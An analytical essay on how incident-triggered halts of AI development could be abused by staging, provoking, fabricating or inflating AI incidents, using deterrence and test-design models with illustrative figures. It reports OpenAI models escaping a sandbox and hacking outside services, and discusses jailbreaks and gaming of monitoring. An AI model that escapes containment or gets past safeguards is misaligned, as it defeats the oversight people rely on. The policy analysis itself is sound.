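# Staged, Provoked or Fabricated AI Incidents Used to Force a Competitor's Halt

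## What an incident-triggered halt is and how one could be forced

An incident-triggered *halt* is a compulsory or agreed stop to training, releasing or offering an AI model after something goes wrong with it. The *trigger* is the event or finding that brings about the halt under some rule, and a *qualifying incident* is one that meets the trigger's conditions. This arrangement is attractive because development can continue unless such an incident occurs. But anyone who can cause a qualifying incident, or convincingly fake one, can also force a halt, and the halted developer's competitors stand to gain from it.

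Similar halts have already happened. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its Claude Fable 5 model on a US government order that followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, according to *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026). Two months later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that it had suspended part of its training.

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what current AI can do. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, using tools such as a web browser. A test environment, or sandbox, is a sealed-off set of computers where a developer can run a model without its actions reaching the outside world. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from causing harm, whether by training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring it or limiting its access. A jailbreak is a way of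 prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden help, from narrow ones, which work only in specific circumstances.

### The conditional halt

In 2023 an open letter called for a general pause on giant AI experiments. A conditional halt, by contrast, would begin only when a particular danger appeared. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, gave an early and detailed version with five steps.

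1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safety measures, perhaps with an auditor's help.
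5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which might sit higher than the danger threshold that started the pause.

Alaga and Schuett sketched four versions, which differ mainly in who can enforce the pause. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the others, they sign a contract with each other, submit to one shared auditor, or obey a law that a regulator enforces. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was the best compromise for the time being, with legal requirements to follow eventually. They left open how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. They wanted a high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous model fails to trigger one.

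Companies then adopted the idea as "if-then commitments", under which development or deployment of a model with capability X stops until mitigations Y are in place. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2024), Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind by December 2024, and sixteen companies had announced plans to write similar ones. People still disagreed about how sure a developer must be before stopping. The forum essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that a developer should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, not only when it is definitely dangerous. This is a sensible safety rule, but it also makes it easier to force a halt by making a safe system look dangerous.

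Alaga and Schuett anticipated this problem. They wrote that a leading company might "dishonestly trigger" pauses to delay its competitors, and that a lagging one might want a pause in order to catch up. They proposed transparent testing and whistleblower protection, reasoning that several teams would have to keep the secret. These remedies reasonably address the case they seem to have had in mind, where a company fakes a failure in its *own* model so that step three stops everyone else. They do much less against an outsider who makes someone else's model look dangerous, because an outsider may need no large team and no access beyond a customer account.

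### Test results and incidents as triggers

The trigger in the 2023 scheme is a test result, which is different from a real-world incident. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly causes consequences such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure or property loss. A failed test does not in itself cause any of these consequences.

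OpenAI had both kinds of evidence in the summer of 2026. In July its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and of four other services, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that internal evaluations of an unreleased model, Astra, had left the company unable to rule out critical hacking ability. OpenAI told Axios that Astra had played no part in the July break-out (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run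 on hold for longer. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Nobody compelled these pauses, so they were not halts in the strict sense defined above, but both kinds of evidence did lead to a stop.

Test results and incidents differ in who can produce them. A test result comes from the developer or an auditor with access to the model, and anyone who doubts it can ask to run the test again. An incident can start with any user. It happens only once, so investigators have to reconstruct it from logs and testimony, some of it from people with a stake in the findings. A rule that accepts incidents as triggers therefore lets outsiders set off a halt, which provides much of the rule's safety value but also creates nearly all of its danger.

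Existing rules on reporting incidents, rather than halting, mostly require that harm has already occurred. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) criticises the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 for this. It proposes that three kinds of event should trigger an immediate response even if no one has been harmed: a model's assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters), and a developer's loss of control over its system. The proposal is meant to prevent missed alarms, in which a qualifying incident brings no halt or, in the paper's case, no response. The opposite error is a false alarm, a halt without a qualifying incident. To cause one, a fraudster would have to produce injured people or wrecked equipment, or forge evidence of them, if the trigger requires harm, but might need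 only a transcript if the trigger is a conversation about a pathogen.

OpenAI's new internal monitoring involves a small-scale version of this trade-off. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have thirty minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That seems right inside a company, where an unnecessary pause may last only a few hours and competitors can't trigger it. The same rule would be much easier to abuse if a national regulator adopted it and let anyone file a complaint.

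### Stopping training and stopping sales

"Pause" can mean a halt on offering a model or a halt on training one. The Fable 5 order concerned access to a finished model, while OpenAI suspended training and research computing in August. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would stop both at once, along with releases and related publications.

Ending the sale of a model costs its developer revenue immediately, and customers who need a replacement may not come back. Everyone can see whether the developer has complied. Stopping a training run delays the developer's work, and outsiders can't easily check that it has stopped. A jailbreak shows a gap in the safeguards around a model that people are using, but it bears only weakly on whether the developer can train the next one safely. A model's escape from a test environment bears directly on training. An accuser who uses evidence about a product on sale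 to argue for halting a rival's training therefore also has to show how that evidence bears on training, and the body that can order the halt ought to notice if this step is missing.

### Four forms of manipulation

The *complainant* is whoever reports an incident to that body. A complaint can mislead in four ways. To tell them apart, suppose that a company called Larkfield sells an AI agent for office work.

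**Staged.** A staged incident is a real event arranged by someone who hides their part in it, so that it looks like the developer's failure. For example, a competitor secretly pays a contractor at a hospital that uses Larkfield's agent, and the contractor sets things up so that the agent deletes a week of appointments. The appointments are gone, and authentic logs show the agent deleting them, so confirming that the event took place doesn't reveal the staging. Investigators need to establish who or what caused the event (attribution), which means finding out who had access beforehand, what they changed and who was paying them. The first criterion in the framework of Gomez and colleagues is whether AI was a causal factor, and in this example it was. None of their eight criteria concerns whether a person arranged the event.

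A **provoked** incident is a real failure of the model, deliberately drawn out by someone who wanted it to fail. Larkfield's competitor has a team work on the agent for a month until it produces a fragment of usable attack code, then reports that an ordinary customer came across it. The evidence that matters is the full record of attempts, including how many there were, how much skill they took, and whether the output would be useful to a criminal. Motive matters little. Red teams, whom developers engage to look for weaknesses, routinely provoke failures too, and a weakness is just as real when a hostile rival finds it. The manipulation lies in hiding the effort, because a failure that took a month to extract carries a different risk from one that any user might hit by accident.

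**Fabricated.** A fabricated incident never happened, and the evidence for it is false testimony or forged records. For example, an activist circulates screenshots in which Larkfield's agent explains how to poison a reservoir, but no such conversation took place. The main question is whether the screenshots are authentic. The obvious check is against Larkfield's own records, but Larkfield is the accused party, so a missing conversation could mean that the activist invented it or that the company deleted it. If the model is open-weight, anybody can download its parameters and run it privately, so the developer may have no record to check.

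An **inflated** incident is a true finding presented as graver than it is. For example, a tester accurately reports that an agent will explain a laboratory technique found in undergraduate textbooks, but a minister is eventually told that the agent provides a recipe for a pandemic. Authenticating the transcript doesn't help, because nobody disputes it. Testing the reported technique on other available models settles the matter by showing whether the accused model adds any danger, though this also requires expert judgement, and experts may honestly disagree.

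The forms combine easily. Someone who provokes a failure may also inflate it, and someone who stages one may need to forge paperwork to hide their involvement. Unlike the other three forms, inflation does not require dishonesty, since a frightened researcher can overstate a result in good faith. The complainant's intent therefore matters much more to a court deciding on punishment than to a regulator deciding whether to lift the halt.

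### Who would want to force a halt

A *rival company* wants a halt on training to gain time, or a halt on sales to gain customers. Alaga and Schuett judged that a pause could make a developer lose millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, and its market position. Competitors pick up some of what the developer loses. A rival also has the expertise to find genuine faults and, often, a legitimate reason to examine the product. However, it has assets a court can seize, and a broad halt would stop its own models too if it builds similar ones.

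A *state* may want to slow another state's developers. Its intelligence service can be patient and hide its role, but the authority that can stop a foreign company is usually that company's own government, which will distrust anything from an adversary. The evidence would have to come through somebody else. Alaga and Schuett considered whether an American pause would let China catch up and thought the fear overblown, partly because Chinese companies then had little incentive to build frontier language models. That reason is much weaker now.

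An *activist group* may want development stopped for its own sake, regardless of which company benefits. Most such groups argue for this openly and don't need tricks. A member who used one would risk the group's credibility, which is its main asset. Alaga and Schuett worried that even sincere alarms could be "wolf cries", and an exposed forgery would do far more damage to the credibility of the next true alarm.

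The complainant could instead be a customer, journalist or employee who believes the report and doesn't know who set up the incident.

### How this differs from sabotage

A more direct way to stop a competitor's project is to disable it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that the great powers already live under a regime they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under this regime, any state that tries to win sole control of vastly superhuman AI has to expect its rivals to disable the attempt. Their ladder of escalation runs from espionage to covert sabotage of training, open cyberattacks on datacentres, physical strikes and then wider hostilities. They had little faith in agreed halts because militaries want the hazardous capabilities that would trigger one and, without verification, each side would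 suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

An engineered incident gets the authorities to stop a project, rather than damaging it directly as sabotage does. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours preventing advanced AI from being built at all, argues that sabotage only delays a developer, who can go back to the last good copy of its model and start again. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises where the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other, development slowed but continued, though the sample was small. A halt order also covers the backup copies, and the target's own government enforces it for as long as doubts about the project last.

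The two also differ in how open they must be. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a form of deterrence, so each side must know that the other is ready to attack. An engineered incident works only while people believe it was an accident, so it deters nobody. It also needs an authority that is able and willing to stop a developer on the basis of a report. Where no such authority exists, as Hendrycks and colleagues assume between great powers, forging an incident achieves little and sabotage is the available tool. A working system of halts would make forging incidents more useful. The two overlap when someone interferes with a system so that it misbehaves in public and then files the complaint. This uses sabotage to stage an incident, and an investigator who looked only for a fault in the model would find one and could miss the sabotage.

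## When engineering an incident pays, and what evidence is then worth

Larkfield's competitor, deciding whether to pay the hospital contractor, faces a bet. Staging the incident costs c whatever happens. With probability p the claim brings a halt on sales of Larkfield's agent, and the competitor gains G. With probability q investigators trace the incident back to the competitor, which then pays a penalty F. On average the competitor ends up with pG − c − qF, so engineering the incident pays when

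pG > c + qF

With illustrative values of p = 0.3, q = 0.2, G = $100 million, c = $5 million and F = $50 million, the expected gain is $30 million and the expected cost is $5 million + $10 million = $15 million. The plan therefore has an expected profit of $15 million. If the authority tightens its checks until only one such claim in ten succeeds, the expected gain falls to $10 million and the plan has an expected loss of $5 million.

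A rule-maker has some influence over every term. In the third column below, one term changes at a time and the others stay at their starting values.

| Term | Starting value | The plan stops paying when | What a rule-maker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a halt | 0.3 | p is below 0.15 | Demand better evidence |
| G, gain from the halt | 100 | G is below 50 | Change the length or scope of the halt |
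| c, cost of engineering | 5 | c is above 20 | Require records that are hard to forge |
| q, chance of exposure | 0.2 | q is above 0.5 | Pay for investigators and keep records longer |
| F, penalty | 50 | F is above 125 | Raise the penalty |

Some of these measures are weaker than they look. Record-keeping rules make an incident harder to fabricate but hardly affect how hard it is to provoke one, which depends on the developer's safeguards. Penalties deter only people whom a court can reach. For a foreign intelligence service, F may be close to zero, and the plan with p = 0.1 then has an expected net gain of 5 after all. Only a p below 0.05 would then deter such a service.

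Since q and F enter as a product, doubling the chance of exposure deters as much as doubling the penalty. If exposure also brings losses beyond the fine, doubling the chance of exposure deters more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar inequality for companies deciding whether to obey data-protection rules. They comply if k < ρ(F + L), where k is the cost of complying, ρ the chance of detection and L a further loss on top of the fine. Doubling ρ doubles the expected loss from both F and L, while doubling the fine doubles only the part from F. In an example from the same study, an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls each year, and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one year and a 69% chance over three. Similarly, investigators with a 20% chance of exposing Larkfield's competitor on each look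 would have a 49% chance over three independent looks, and the plan's profit would fall from 15 to less than 1.

The inequality treats the halt and the exposure as unrelated events, which makes the plan look slightly more profitable than it is. If exposure always came early enough to cancel the halt before it produced any gain, the expected gain would be 24 instead of 30 and the profit 9 instead of 15. But customers who have already switched suppliers may not switch back, so late exposure leaves most of G intact.

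### What a competitor's halt is worth

The economics of G predates AI. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) examines when a firm profits by making its competitors' business more expensive. In predatory pricing, a firm sells cheaply until its rival gives up, then tries to recover its losses. By contrast, a firm that raises its rival's costs can profit at once, without driving the rival out of the market or having more money than the rival. Salop and Scheffman's example is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the firm that wants it almost nothing. A halt on sales is an extreme case of raising a rival's costs, because the halted developer can't supply the product at any cost.

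Their formal model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms, which take that price and produce until the cost of one more unit equals it. The dominant firm picks an action that raises the fringe's marginal cost by ΔMC and its own average cost by ΔAC. The action pays, even if the dominant firm sells no more than before, when

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) ε_s)

Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and ε_s measures how strongly the fringe expands. With a share of 60%, ε = 1 and ε_s = 2, the right-hand side is 2.25, so the action must hurt the fringe at least 2.25 times as much as it hurts the dominant firm. If buyers can't do without the product, ε is near zero and the ratio falls to nearly 1. So a halt on one supplier's sales should be worth most to its competitors when customers have built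 their work around AI agents and must buy from somebody.

As a model of a halt rule, this omits what matters to a regulator, namely the evidence, the judge and the chance of exposure, which amounts to setting p = 1 and q = 0. Its market structure is also wrong, since a few large developers compete at the frontier and the one that lags may have the strongest motive. A halt on training fits even less well because it delays an investment without changing the cost of serving a customer, whereas the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. Salop and Scheffman thought that courts often had no benefit to weigh against the harm in such cases, because cost increases generally raise prices and don't help consumers. A halt after a true alarm does benefit the public, so an authority can't dismiss a complaint merely because a competitor profits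 from it.

### How engineered reports weaken genuine ones

Suppose an authority receives 100 reports in a year, 90 about genuine qualifying incidents and 10 about engineered ones. Its check passes 95% of genuine reports and 50% of engineered ones, and every report that passes brings a halt. On average, the authority accepts 85.5 genuine reports and 5 engineered ones, so 94.5% of the reports it accepts are genuine. If engineered reports rise to 60 while everything else stays the same, it accepts 30 of them, and the genuine share drops to 74%. Each accepted report then deserves less belief, even though the genuine ones are no weaker than before.

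The authority can respond with a stricter check that passes 80% of genuine reports and 10% of engineered ones. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Check | Engineered reports filed | Genuine accepted | Engineered accepted | Genuine share of accepted | Genuine rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 10 | 85.5 | 5 | 94.5% | 4.5 |
| Looser | 60 | 85.5 | 30 | 74% | 4.5 |
| Stricter | 60 | 72 | 6 | 92% | 18 |
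| Stricter | 10 | 72 | 1 | 98.6% | 18 |

The stricter check brings the genuine share back to 92%, but it rejects 18 genuine reports instead of about 5, and each rejection is a missed alarm. With 60 engineered reports, it prevents 24 false alarms, which are engineered reports that get through, and adds 13.5 missed ones. With 10, it prevents only 4 and still adds 13.5. If the two errors are equally bad, the stricter check is worth using once there are about 34 engineered reports a year. If a missed alarm is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 340 a year.

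That comparison takes the number of engineered reports as given, but the number depends partly on the check. Under the looser check, the pass rate p for an engineered report is 0.5. With the other numbers from the inequality, an engineered incident then earns a profit of 35, which is enough incentive for the number of such reports to rise from 10 to 60. Under the stricter check, p is 0.1 and the same incident loses 5. Suppose the stricter check therefore brings the number back down to 10, all filed by people whom no penalty deters. The fair comparison is then between the table's second and fourth rows, where the stricter check gives 29 fewer false alarms and 13.5 more missed alarms. That is an improvement unless a missed alarm is more than about twice as bad as a false one.

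The stricter check is hard to maintain. Once it has deterred most engineered reports, officials see it rejecting 18 genuine reports a year to keep out a handful of engineered ones, so relaxing it looks sensible. If they relax it, the engineered reports return.

Judging the same evidence more strictly reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better evidence reduces both. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes satellites that would check other satellites for nuclear warheads, in two stages to reduce both errors. The first inspection has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which gives at most about ten false positives, and a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead among all the satellites. Any satellite it flags gets a closer inspection that can settle whether it carries a warhead. Suppose the halting authority added a second check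 to the looser one, and that this check passed 99% of genuine reports and 5% of engineered ones. Even with 60 engineered reports, 98% of the reports it accepted would be genuine, and it would lose only 5.4 genuine ones in all. A satellite can be inspected twice because the warhead stays in orbit. Investigators can likewise repeat a reported jailbreak, but they can't rerun the morning on which Larkfield's agent deleted the appointments.

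An authority would also have to measure its pass rates. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathers public reports of AI systems deceiving or working against their users, counts a report as credible only if it scores at least 5 out of 9, and marks down reports where another explanation is at least as plausible. Some inauthentic reports may still get through. To measure how often that happens, an authority would have to test its check on forgeries it had made itself.

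### Setting the bar when people can falsify

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) asks which test is best when the person being tested can cheat at a cost. Its leading example is car emissions, where manufacturers have installed software that lowers emissions during the test. Each car has a true quality s, and the regulator wants to approve cars with s ≥ 0. The manufacturer always wants approval, which is worth 1 to it, and can secretly make a car of quality s look like one of quality t. This costs γc(t|s), where c grows with the distance between s and t, and γ scales the cost. The regulator announces the test in advance and sticks to it.

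The best test sets a pass mark above the true standard. Manufacturers whose cars meet the standard but miss the mark cheat to reach it, which does no harm because those cars deserve approval anyway. Makers of bad cars would have to cheat more, and for most of them it isn't worth the money. Where cheating is cheaper, the test also gives slightly substandard cars a small chance of passing honestly, so that their makers gain nothing by cheating.

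In one case that Perez-Richet and Skreta plot, car quality is spread evenly from −3 to 2 and the cost of cheating over a distance d is γd/(1 + d). With γ = 2, a pass mark of 1 sorts the cars perfectly. With γ = 1.3, the regulator has to raise the mark to 2, the highest quality. All the good cars still pass, but so do up to 13% of cars just below the true standard. With γ = 1, the regulator must also turn away a fifth of the good cars to keep the very bad ones from cheating. If cheating costs nothing, the regulator might as well decide without the test. A technology that reveals cheating helps most when cheating costs little, because it lets the regulator mark a result down in proportion to the manipulation behind it.

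This fits the rule for ending a halt well. A developer that wants to resume work is in the manufacturer's position. Alaga and Schuett considered a higher threshold for resuming, which amounts to a raised pass mark.

The model fits the start of a halt badly, because there the person who might cheat is the complainant, who wants the authority to find the AI system dangerous. One can relabel it so that s measures how serious an incident was and "approval" means ordering the halt. But then the best test relies on people with genuine complaints exaggerating them to reach the raised bar. A rival would readily do that but an honest customer would not, so the customer's true report falls short and becomes a missed alarm. The cost assumption suits an inflated incident, since a bigger exaggeration is easier to expose, but not a fabricated one, since a forged transcript about a pandemic takes no more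 effort to type than one about a rude reply. The model also leaves out the developer, who holds the logs and would like the incident to look trivial.

*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an examiner who can't commit in advance and may keep testing for as long as she likes, at a cost. A bad candidate can work to imitate a good one, and the need to deter this limits how intensively she can test. She ends up either deciding correctly after a costly delay or deciding at once and risking a mistake. Under a halt rule, if the developer must stop selling while the authority investigates, the delay gives a rival what it wants. If the developer may carry on, the delay falls on whoever a dangerous model might hurt. An examiner who could commit would keep the test constant throughout, even when she is nearly certain of the answer. Officials tempted to relax a strict check would need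 the same discipline.

### Tracing an incident to whoever arranged it

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, built their model for cyberattacks, where the victim often can't tell who is responsible. One of several potential attackers may get an opportunity to strike, and each knows privately how much it would gain. The defender sees only a noisy signal and then decides whom, if anyone, to punish. She wants to punish the attacker but loses if she punishes someone innocent. She can perceive an attack that never happened, fail to notice one that did, or blame the wrong party. Their example of the first mistake is an apparent Russian attempt on the Democratic National Committee's voter database in 2018, which was actually a simulated attack by hackers the Michigan Democratic Party had hired.

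In their model, an attacker strikes when its gain, as a fraction of the penalty, exceeds the increase in its chance of punishment from striking. The simple inequality instead counts the whole chance of punishment. If Larkfield's competitor runs an 8% risk of wrongful blame even when it does nothing, a 20% chance of exposure deters it only as much as 12% would, and the plan's profit rises from 15 to 19. Careless accusations against competitors therefore encourage real attacks.

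When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so all of them attack more often. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does replacing a wrong attribution with no attribution, but other improvements can backfire. Baliga and colleagues give an example with a single attacker, whose attacks set off an ambiguous signal three times in four. The same signal appears a quarter of the time when nothing has happened. The attacker strikes 25% of the time. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that appears in a quarter of attacks and never otherwise. When the code is missing, she becomes more inclined to think that nothing happened, so she punishes the ambiguous signal less often, and the attacker strikes 33% of the time. An authority that could sometimes prove forgery beyond doubt might likewise become too ready to clear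 everyone else. The remedy in the model is to commit to a punishment policy in advance, which makes every attacker strike less, although the best policy need not be harsher after every signal.

The model fits poorly because Baliga and colleagues assume that no attacker gains or loses when the defender punishes another. Someone who wants a halt gains because the authority acts against somebody else. In their model, a more aggressive defender always deters. Here, an authority that becomes quicker to halt the accused developer raises p and encourages engineering, whereas one that becomes quicker to pursue dishonest complainants raises q and discourages it. A halt rule therefore has to treat these two kinds of toughness separately.

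Their result on false-flag attacks, in which one attacker poses as another, probably applies in part to staged AI incidents. An attacker does best to imitate a party that is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because people will believe the false attribution. By the same reasoning, the most convenient target for a staged incident would be a developer already known for carelessness.

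### Several judges, several accusers

An authority could also spread the decision over several people. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, considers four states that jointly own a deterrent, perhaps a nuclear one, and vote on whether to retaliate. Each vote is right or wrong with some probability, and Aambø compares how well different voting rules separate real attacks from false ones. Equal votes do best on average, and a single decider does worst by a wide margin. When two votes out of four are enough, the coalition retaliates after 92% of real attacks and 12% of false ones, averaged over thirteen of the fourteen sets of probabilities Aambø tried.

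This is the closest recent model of the trade-off between false and missed alarms, but it depends on the voters being honest and making independent mistakes. If each of the four voters catches 85% of real attacks and falls for 5% of false ones, requiring two votes out of four catches 98.8% of real attacks and accepts only 1.4% of false ones. But if all four examine the same forged transcript and it fools one, it will probably fool the rest, and the panel is then hardly better than a single judge. A panel for AI incidents would need members who examine different evidence, such as the developer's logs, the complainant's device and a fresh attempt to reproduce the behaviour.

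Adding up weak complaints about one developer until they justify a halt may also make those complaints less informative. The argument for adding them up is that if an accused person has committed each of two offences with probability 0.8, and the two are independent, the chance that he has committed at least one is 96%. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models witnesses who have private reasons to accuse or keep quiet and who fear retaliation if the accusation fails. When a judge pools the accusations and the punishment is severe, it takes two accusers to convict. An offender responds by committing at most one offence, and the real witness, expecting no one to back her up, becomes less willing to speak, so the reports carry little information. They stay informative when the judge treats each accusation separately.

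In Pei and Strulovici's model, the accused chooses whether to offend, which fits concealment by a developer better than an unexpected AI failure. The advice still seems sound for halts, for the simpler reason that one rival can arrange several complainants. Pei and Strulovici also consider an extension that punishes false accusers who are later exposed. An authority that copied this would have to avoid deterring honest complainants, who would gain far less than G and might not accept even a small risk of wrongful punishment.

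### False alarms in agreements between states

Recent work on AI agreements is mostly about how much detection is enough to stop states from cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that verification could be far from perfect and still support cooperation, because a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous for everyone. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, solves a game in which two countries agree to pause development of more capable models and either may secretly carry on. In the worked example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected and 1.0 if both race. If the other side detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Gan assumed these payoffs and did not base them on data.

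Every finding in this game is true and public. Gan says that false findings would need a richer model and could make agreement harder. A crude extension adds a 10% chance that a false finding restarts the race even though both countries have complied, and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. It suggests that compliance would be worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and that the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 32% to 39%. Each country would also have less to gain by paying for monitoring. The two countries could sustain the pause until roughly month 8, compared with about month 19 in Gan's original example.

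Checking each finding carefully also takes time, which can be a drawback. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it catches up. Catching up takes 12 months at the start but under 6 by month 24, and the other side has that long to respond. According to Gan, a one-month delay in responding shortens the sustainable pause from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay shortens it to 10.9. Time spent checking whether a finding is genuine would presumably count as delay. Verification research can miss this if it stops at detection, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) does, and leaves open what should follow.

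Unlike the hospital incident, a false finding in Gan's game ends a halt on development instead of starting one. On Gan's payoffs neither government would want that, since both prefer the pause to the race. A developer losing money under the pause might want it, and so might a third country hoping that the agreement would collapse.

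## How the scope of a halt changes who would want to force one

So far, G has meant what one competitor gains when an authority stops one developer. An authority can also stop several developers at once, which changes the gain for everybody.

Suppose there are four developers and an activist group that wants all of them to stop. A leads the market, B is a large rival in the same country, C is a small company there whose models are too small for the rule to apply, and S operates abroad. A developer that is still running gains 10 for each rival halted. A halted developer ends up at −5 whatever happens to the others, and the activists gain 5 for each halted developer. One unit is $10 million, so a gain of 10 equals the $100 million in the Larkfield example.

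| Who has to stop | A | B | C | S | Activists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | −5 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +5 |
| A and B | −5 | −5 | +20 | +20 | +10 |
| All four | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | +20 |

In these units, engineering an incident costs 0.5 and the expected penalty is 1, so the plan is profitable on average when pG is more than 1.5. If p is 0.3, the gain G must be more than 5. When the halt covers only A, B, C and S each expect a profit of 1.5, and the activists break even. When it covers A and B, B expects to lose 3, while the expected profit of C and S triples to 4.5. When it covers everyone, only the activists expect a net gain.

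Widening a halt therefore removes the motive of each developer it covers and strengthens the motive of everyone else. The authority then needs better evidence to deter those who remain outside it. With a halt on A and B, p has to fall below 7.5% instead of 15%. For S, if no court can reach it, p has to fall below 2.5% instead of 5%. The widest halt would remove the companies' motive, but it would need an international agreement to bind S and a rule without a size threshold to bind C.

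The activists' +20 probably overstates the danger they pose, because the example gives them the same costs as a company and leaves out the credibility they would lose if exposed.

### Changing the assumptions

The last row of the table holds only if every halted developer is worse off. A developer that is behind may gain from any delay, even one that stops its own work. Alaga and Schuett worried that developers restricted to small models during a pause would work on new techniques, which could combine into a sudden jump when the pause ended. Such a period would suit a developer that was far behind. If it were worth x to B, B would end up at x − 5 under the widest halt, and would gain from forcing that halt if x were more than 10. A chance to catch up worth a little over $100 million would therefore be enough for B to be willing to stop the whole industry, including itself.

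The foreign developer's gain may be smaller than the table implies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to distil (train their own models on) and weaker algorithms to steal. If this reduced S's gain from 10 to 4 for each halted rival, a halt on A alone would no longer be worth forcing, but a halt on A and B still would. The argument is stronger for a long halt on training than for a short one on sales, because S can sell the models it already has. After the US government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported that open-source models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI might benefit. A foreign company can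 gain in this way without having helped cause the halt.

Complainants can't always know how far a halt will spread. B knows in the example whether the halt will include it, but it wouldn't know under coordinated pausing, where the pause extends to models "similar" to the one that failed. Alaga and Schuett suggested architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures of similarity but didn't choose between them. If B thinks a halt on A will spread to its own models with probability s, its expected gain is 10(1 − s) − 5s, or 10 − 15s, which falls to zero when s reaches two thirds. Some vagueness about scope therefore deters large rivals with similar products. It doesn't deter C or S, which gain even more if B has to stop too, and it leaves honest developers unsure what the rule requires.

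### One model or the whole company, sales or training

A halt on one model is worth less to competitors than a halt on the whole company, because some customers move to the developer's other models. For instance, if more than half of Fable's customers stayed with Anthropic, a rival's gain would fall from 10 to below 5, and forcing the halt would no longer be worthwhile. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic's smaller and cheaper Opus 5 overtook Fable 5 in business spending after Opus 5 launched in late July. Fable had already returned to the market by then, so the figures show only that many customers will accept a cheaper model from the same supplier.

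Halting sales and halting training also benefit different competitors. A halt on A's sales helps any competent supplier, while the gain from a halt on A's training builds slowly and goes mostly to competitors close enough to overtake A.

If everyone has to stop training but can keep selling, A may benefit, because it still has the best model on the market and nobody can release a better one. This effect works against the catching up described above. Which is stronger depends largely on whether research stops too, because the laggards can close the gap if it continues, while the developers stay in roughly the same order if it stops. Alaga and Schuett wanted developers to stop publishing related research but were less sure that they should stop the research itself.

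A size threshold also matters more the longer a halt on training lasts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would limit training by the number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, it uses. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about two years. A fixed threshold would gradually let small developers build what the large ones had to stop building, so C's gain from the halt would grow every year. This is one reason the draft also restricts research and lets officials change the thresholds.

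### How long it lasts and who has to prove what

If a halt on A's sales gives a rival one unit every ten days, the gain of 10 corresponds to a halt of 100 days.

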